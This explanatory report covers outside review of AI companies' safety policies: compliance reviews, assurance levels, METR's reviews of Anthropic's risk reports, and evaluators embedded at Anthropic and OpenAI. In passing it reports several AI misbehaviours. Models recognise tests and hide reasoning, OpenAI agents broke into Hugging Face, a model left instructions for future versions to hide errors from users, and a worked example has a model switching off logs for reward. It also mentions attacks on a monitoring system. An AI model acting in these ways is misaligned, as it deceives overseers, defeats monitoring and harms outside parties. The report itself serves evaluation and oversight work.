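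A reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights is one more person a thief could target. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count isn't specific to reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how often they leak information. Companies can log every file a reviewer opens, divide sensitive material among several people, keep some documents in a supervised room, and vet reviewers as they would vet new employees. A review may also improve security by finding weaknesses.

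The company also pays the reviewer's fees and loses staff time to interviews and document requests. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so they are a bigger burden for small developers. An internal review beforehand can save money by letting the company fix the easy problems first, but not every company is set up to do one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve developers it assessed a score of zero for involving internal audit.

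False comfort is probably the most serious of these drawbacks for people outside the company. A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially if it is a small firm with one large client. The value of a reputation for rigour gives reviewers a reason to be strict, but only if outsiders see enough of their work to judge it. Reviewers can also find fault wrongly and damage a company that did what it promised.

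Even an honest reviewer, like an internal auditor, depends on what staff are willing to say. Employees may stay quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or hold shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help, and some employees may tell an outsider what they have not told their managers. Homewood and colleagues also cite research that people tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That research comes from other settings, however, and nobody has yet measured whether a compliance review makes an AI company follow its safety policy more closely.

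### What Anthropic and G42 have promised

Anthropic and G42 were the only developers that Homewood and colleagues found to have committed to such reviews.

Anthropic had promised a roughly annual review by May 2025 at the latest, so the first would have been due by about the middle of 2026. Anthropic's page of policy updates, as it stood on 26 May 2026, does not mention a review, and no published one has been found elsewhere. One may have taken place in private, since Anthropic has promised to commission reviews but has not promised to publish them. In the wording that METR quotes from around May 2025, Anthropic expected to revise the list of commitments that the review covers, because nobody had done such a review for a policy of this kind before.

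Anthropic's current policy answers only one of the six questions, the timing of the review. It limits the review to "main procedural commitments" without listing them, and doesn't say who will do the review, what they will see, or what will happen after a bad finding. Anthropic is more specific about the outsiders who comment on its risk reports. For example, they may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic could add one sentence to apply the same conditions to the compliance reviewer.

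G42 announced in February 2025 that it would carry out internal governance audits and have annual external reviews of its compliance. G42's online summary of its policy mentions annual transparency reports but not the external reviews, and it is unclear whether any of these reviews have taken place. The summary also describes a governance board that checks compliance and investigates breaches, but the board is internal, made up of G42's general counsel and three of its managers for risk and responsible AI.

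### Limited and reasonable assurance

If a review does appear, readers will need to know how much confidence to place in it. Accountants use two standard levels of assurance. When they audit a company's annual accounts, they give reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. They test records, confirm balances with banks, and state an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects, meaning free of errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. In a more modest engagement called a review, they give limited assurance. They mostly question managers and look for odd patterns in the figures, then report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong.

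For a safety policy, the two conclusions might read:

A reviewer giving limited assurance might write, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company released a model without the required tests." A reviewer giving reasonable assurance might write, "In our opinion, the company carried out the required tests before every release this year."

A limited-assurance conclusion states that the reviewer found no sign of non-compliance. This can be true because the company complied or because the reviewer saw very little, so readers need a description of the reviewer's work to judge it. To give reasonable assurance that the company complied, the reviewer needs enough evidence to support that claim for every release, including evidence that the list of releases is complete.

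*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to four "AI Assurance Levels". The audits it proposes are broader than compliance reviews because the auditor also judges a company's practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry. The paper describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What a reader can conclude | What may still be wrong | Time and cost |
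|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; organisation chart; signed company statements | Standard tests and documents revealed no glaring problem with one system | Hidden abilities; staff not following the documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| **2. Moderate** | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; full safety cases; interviews across teams | Staff followed the procedures the auditor examined, and the sampled test results hold up | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
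| **3. High** | All models, including their weights; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year |
| **4. Very high** | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company complied, even if it had strong reasons and ample means to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year |

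For compliance, the biggest difference is between the first two levels. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot tell whether staff do what the documents require. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit. A level 2 auditor could report that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. Homewood and colleagues' minimalist review uses much the same company documents as level 1, so it also cannot establish whether staff follow them.

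The lower levels also allow what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company is mistaken for a finding about the whole. An auditor might confirm that a public model passed every required check, while staff were using a more capable internal model that had passed none of them. Or the company might change a filter the week after the auditor left. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw the conclusion if they change.

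They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Only level 1 was achievable when they wrote in January 2026. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought the upper levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. Five of the authors, including Brundage, Dreksler and Homewood, also worked on the 2025 guide to compliance reviews, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of outside review.

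### What a sample can miss

A level 2 auditor examines only a sample of a company's decisions, so the sample's size and how the auditor chooses it both matter. Suppose a company made 100 safety decisions in a year, such as waiving a test or approving a release, and five broke the policy. The auditor has time to check 20, picked at random.

The reviewer misses all five breaches if they all fall among the 80 files that stay closed. The chance that a given breach is among those 80 is 80/100. If it is, 79 closed files remain among the other 99, so the chance for the next breach is 79/99, and so on:

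80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The company would therefore get a clean report about 32 percent of the time. To bring this below 5 percent, the reviewer would have to open 45 files. If there were only one breach, a sample of 20 would miss it 80 percent of the time, even if that breach had led to the release of a dangerous model.

Reviewers can improve these odds by looking first at the decisions most likely to be in breach, such as those made just before a launch, close to a threshold, or over a staff objection. Suppose 25 of the 100 decisions fit this description. The table shows the chance of missing all five breaches, depending on how many of the breaches are among those 25.

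| Breaches among the 25 risky decisions | 20 files at random | 20 risky files | 15 risky files and 5 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the five | 32% | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Two of the five | 32% | 3.3% | 12% |
| None | 32% | 100% | 70% |

Choosing risky files makes a clean report on a non-compliant company very unlikely if the reviewer has a fairly good idea of where breaches happen. But if the reviewer is wrong, a sample of only risky files finds no breaches. Mixing in randomly chosen files reduces that risk, in exchange for a slightly lower chance of detecting breaches when the reviewer is right. It also means staff can't count on routine decisions going unchecked. The reviewer should choose the random files personally, without help from the team under review.

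The reviewer can estimate how common breaches are only from the random part of the sample. If 3 of 20 random files contain breaches, the estimate is that roughly 15 percent of all decisions do, with a wide margin of error. Three breaches in 20 files chosen as risky show that the company broke its policy at least three times, but not how common breaches are elsewhere.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a breach on opening the file and the list of 100 decisions is complete. A release that nobody recorded as a safety decision isn't on the list, so no sample can include it. The reviewer should compare the list with records kept outside the safety team, such as release dates, logs of who used which model, and accounts of how the company used its computing power.

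### Does procedural review reward paperwork?

A procedural review could pass a company that documents weak tests perfectly and fail one that tests its models thoroughly but keeps poor notes. Homewood and colleagues themselves warn that reviews of vague commitments can turn into box-ticking. Anthropic's compliance review excludes "substantive outcomes", which strengthens the objection.

Nobody can judge an outcome without a record of the steps that led to it. Suppose a model scored 20 percent on a biology test where 50 percent would have triggered stronger safeguards. If the team did not record which version it tested, with what tools and over how many attempts, even an excellent biologist could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out. A reviewer also cannot infer compliance from the absence of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and a company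 that skipped every test would probably get through the year without one.

Records let a reviewer judge the work but don't guarantee its quality. The reviewer can check whether a file describes what happened by rerunning a few of the evaluations and comparing the scores, as Brundage and colleagues propose for level 2, and by asking the people involved how they reached the decision. If no test result or objection changed any of the 20 sampled decisions, the reviewer should ask whether the procedure influences what the company does at all.

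Companies also have a reason to keep fewer records. Homewood and colleagues note that evidence a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly could help establish negligence in court. If reviewers report only breaches that documents prove, the company with the fewest records will look the most compliant. Reviewers should therefore treat a missing record of a required step as a finding in itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for access, under which auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason.

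## Outside review of a company's risk reports

A compliance reviewer can confirm that a company published its risk report on time and with the right approvals. It is harder to check whether the report is correct, because the report is an argument, and the reviewer has to judge both whether the evidence is accurate and whether it supports the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, so a reviewer can check each claim for both errors. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four sub-claims support this, drawing on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those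 models' behavior. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of the sub-claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

Four modest claims may not add up to a strong one if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with arbitrary figures, that a reviewer initially sees a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model is five times as likely as a dangerous one to pass each of two tests. If the tests are independent, two passes reduce that chance to about 1 percent. But if a dangerous model that passes the first test would always pass the second, for instance because it recognises when it is being tested, the second pass adds nothing and the chance stays at about 5 percent. A reviewer can examine this kind of reasoning from the text alone, but needs the company's data to check that the model really passed.

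### What Anthropic's policy requires

In each risk report, Anthropic must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and its safeguards. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

Anthropic has promised to "work toward" regular outside review of its risk reports, and calls the practice an experiment. Review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and development (R&D). A report is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent an outside reader from meaningfully judging whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust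 can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so an organisation whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies would be a poor choice. Neither the organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff.

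Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, and may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers are not entitled to the data behind the report, and Anthropic expects to spend only "some time" on their follow-up questions.

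The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, which main claims are doubtful and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. Anthropic must mark each redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason, often commercial secrecy or public safety. The reviewer compares this version with the private one and comments on how much is missing, whether the stated reasons are right, whether Anthropic has weighed them fairly against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any missing passage matters to a disagreement. Reviewers must not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

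### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic tried this kind of review before its policy provided for it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

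METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

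One item on the checklist exposed an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only read the report could not have discovered this.

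METR graded the main claims separately. In its scheme, a "non-critical" issue is significant but does not overturn the report's conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agrees |
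| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agrees |
| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agrees |

METR thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on the absence of suspicious reasoning and had underestimated how much Opus 4's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. Companies could not rely on limited abilities for long, since each new model is more capable than the last.

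An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections, though some of the issues in the published version were new.

METR found the redactions small, correctly marked and justified on balance. They covered details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data, which competitors could have used. One redacted passage explained how Anthropic ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models, and METR asked for a summary of it. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power needed to reach the same performance with unchanged methods. METR considered this estimate important to its conclusion but could not verify it directly.

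### Two reviews in spring 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments relied more on subjective judgement than it wanted. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The first report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and appeared on 10 February.

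METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report dated 11 February and a revised version received on 3 March. It saw five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, as well as other internal material. According to an automatically written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR judged the risk to be low but was again concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. METR expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March revision.

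METR was more critical of the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still have been very low.

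METR had seen non-public material for this review too, and published two versions of it. In the updated version, METR took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make and still found the support inadequate. METR (2026) recommends the original because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing both is good practice, because readers can't tell from a verdict on the corrected text alone how well the company had reasoned without help.

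### The two sections reviewed from August

In its second risk report, published in mid-August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the ceiling of the company's best tests.

METR did a light review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence but could not verify the evidence itself. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

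Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it, whereas confidentiality is the only restriction on reviewers under its policy. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to its comments but did not alter any conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms. The review appeared on 20 October, more than two months after the report, too late to improve the version most people had read.

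The automated R&D section received far more scrutiny. METR reviewed it as part of an investigation from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw the private report, test scores of unreleased models and other internal data, and interviewed researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

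This time Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's own publications. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot repeat METR's reasoning. In a summary reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

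Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to METR, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold the causes, but a much weaker reason to withhold the size of the speed-up or the company's uncertainty about it.

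### Had progress doubled?

The clearest disagreement in the series was about the size of the speed-up. One way for Anthropic to reach its automated R&D threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, with automated research as a plausible and substantial cause.

In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

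METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic can fairly answer that 1.97 is below 2 and that it expected the true figure to be lower still, but the public sentence presents as settled a question the company privately considered open. McCandlish's reply to METR does not address the August wording.

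METR's later estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle the matter either. Its confidence interval is wide enough that the true value could easily be above 2. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic finished after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. thezvi notes that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, so the July figure may have been lower. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

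More test scores would narrow the interval, but METR and Anthropic would also have to agree on a baseline for comparing progress. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true multiple is higher than 1.9. But the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models. If that progress was faster than METR's baseline, the multiple would be lower. To settle the question, Anthropic should publish the baseline period and its rate of progress before it measures the next model.

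The cause of the speed-up is less of an obstacle. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's view that most of the acceleration was due to AI and that growth in training compute was not responsible. This finding appears to be enough, since the policy requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause. Staff estimates of their own productivity are little help in measuring the size of the speed-up. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, while measured progress had only about doubled.

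If the evidence stays this close to the threshold, whether the threshold counts as crossed will depend on who has the burden of proof. The standard Anthropic accepted in 2024 required the company to show that a capability was absent, so "plausible we do exceed" would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. Under the current policy, a threshold counts as crossed when Anthropic determines that it has been, so an uncertain result leaves the company below it. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by promising, for example, to treat the threshold as crossed unless it is 90 percent confident that the multiple is below 2.

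### When the company decides what gets reviewed

The disputed number also affects whether Anthropic must have the report reviewed externally. External review becomes mandatory only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold. In August, Anthropic concluded that this had not happened yet, so review remained voluntary. An outside reviewer would be most useful when the company might be wrongly placing itself below the threshold, but the company isn't required to use one in that case.

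In March, GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund criticised the narrow conditions under which Anthropic must get an outside review, and warned that the company would effectively be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews regularly. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by committing to work with them. The Trust has since gained the power to request a review, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic invited METR to do a review even though its policy did not require one. It could make review mandatory whenever it cannot confidently rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

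METR carried out all five reviews, so it could apply what it learned in one to the next. But any mistake in its approach could also recur, and no second reviewer examined the same material to catch it. METR also covered only some of the risks. Its *Updates* page lists no review of Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic disclosed in August that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers for these risks. A reviewer who read only the report would probably have missed the gap too, but one with a biologist on the team and access to the classifier logs might have found it.

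Even with wide access, METR worked largely from records that Anthropic had produced. The progress estimate, for instance, uses the company's own capability index and its scores for models that outsiders cannot test. Repeating some of the tests behind those scores would be a stronger check than recalculating the trend.

The reviews are also slow compared with model development. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the cut-off date. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models. METR's wider investigation took them into account, but its agreement with the August report's finding of low risk covers only the July models.

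## Evaluators working inside the company: access, independence and the right to publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports largely from records that Anthropic had produced, and published its verdict on the July models in November. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. The evaluator can look up information without waiting for the company to select it, and can start work while a model is still in training.

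Most outside testing has taken place shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this does not adequately manage the risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them. A company's own staff and automated agents use a new model first. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test inside the company, so a check before public launch would not have protected against them.

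Some problems also begin in training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Someone who tests only the finished model might notice that it hides errors, but couldn't see when this began or what had rewarded it. They might not notice at all if the model recognises the test. Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need access to a model's internal activity, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

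There is also a case for repeating checks. UK AISI lists several events that should prompt new tests, such as a model beating the previous best scores during training, a new tool being connected to it, or outsiders finding a way for users to get more out of it. After examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR concluded that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its release. An evaluator working inside the company can repeat checks without negotiating access each time.

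### Putting a safety claim to the test

Apollo Research published a design for such work in September 2026. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces them:

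- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first claim concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. An evaluator could test the claim as follows, with invented figures:

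1. **Fix the meaning.** The evaluator and the company agree which training run the claim covers and what counts as subversion, for example switching off a log. They also agree that training "incentivises" subversion if attempts that include it earn more than other attempts at the same task.
2. **Search for a counterexample.** In 10,000 attempts at one coding task, the evaluator finds 50 in which the model switched off the log. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.9, and the rest earned 0.6. The model would tend to learn from this association even if switching off the log had not helped it to solve the task. The claim is false for this run.
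3. **Follow the behaviour through training.** The evaluator gives the same task to checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model. If the rate rises from 0.1 percent in the first to 2 percent in the last, training probably taught the behaviour. If the rate was 2 percent throughout, the model had probably learned it at an earlier stage.
4. **Check the repair.** If the company noticed the problem and changed the reward, the evaluator tests whether the model stopped switching off the log or only stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

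A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, as are clean trials in a capability evaluation. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen attempts showed no subversion, a run of ten million could still contain 10,000 cases. An evaluator can therefore disprove this claim with one well-documented task but can never fully verify it by sampling, so the evaluator should say how much of the run the search covered.

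The amount of material limits how much evaluators can read themselves. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

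Testing stated claims gives the work a clear end point and shows readers which claims held up. But it directs the evaluator's attention to dangers that somebody has already described. A second evaluator with no fixed list of claims could look for other dangers.

### From the pledges to the agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to embed evaluators, with "employee-like access". Both companies would still choose which evaluators to admit. Days earlier, Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

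The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed it. Among other voluntary steps, they promised to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under this wording, a company could comply either by having its documents briefly reviewed or by hosting a team for a year.

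Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

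METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **First** (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| **Second** | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| **Third** (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

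SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR's reviews did not cover. This review is useful, but SecureBio needs permission to publish it. If it doesn't appear, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic blocked it.

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and Transluce studies how to evaluate AI systems. The next table combines OpenAI's post, as Mowshowitz and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote it, with Apollo's statements and press reports. "Not stated" means that the term appears in none of these sources.

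| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The four claims about subversion | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, was still under discussion | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient; in 2027, how their results affect release decisions |
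| **Access** | Agreed models, checkpoints, code, training data and rewards; authorised employees | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| **Duration** | Four months, six people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Payment** | Not stated | Not stated | METR takes none for risk assessments | Not stated |
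| **Publication** | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Not stated | Not stated |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, so its assessment could catch dangers that fall outside Apollo's four claims. Unlike the other three, Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it doesn't provide assurance to anyone outside the company.

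The other signatories have made less visible use of outsiders. Google and Meta had taken part in METR's spring exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says this exercise involved more non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier evaluations. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing, including Google DeepMind's, still took place inside the companies.

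### How close OpenAI's terms come to an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion.

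OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors get the tools and models that matter most for testing the relevant safety claims.

That is a fair defence of the material access. Apollo can query unreleased checkpoints and see what the company rewarded in training, which a tester with ten days on an API cannot do. Even an ordinary OpenAI employee may not have all of that access. But employees can informally ask a colleague why a test disappeared from the schedule, or follow up an odd remark without first describing it to management. An assessor with a fixed list of models, periods and contacts will mostly answer questions that the two organisations thought of beforehand. The critics are therefore right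 that the agreements, though they go beyond ordinary pre-release testing, fall short of Altman's promise.

The rule on contacts has some value for staff. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information, employees have good reason to want a written list of permitted conversations. But OpenAI writes the list. It could keep the protection and give up some control over the list by letting assessors add a fixed number of employees, perhaps ten. OpenAI could refuse one of them only if it recorded a reason.

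Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wanted evaluators to ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

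Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to this standard, since Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Even so, access does not make up for a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He is commenting without inside knowledge, but the Hugging Face inquiry supports his point about the volume of material. A team of six can investigate a few questions well, and should publish a list of the questions it did not investigate.

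### What the evaluators may publish

Evaluators' publication rights have improved quickly. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. The two worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive passages. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators couldn't disclose these redactions themselves. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the summary was complete.

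Apollo has better terms. It will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, and name any question it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

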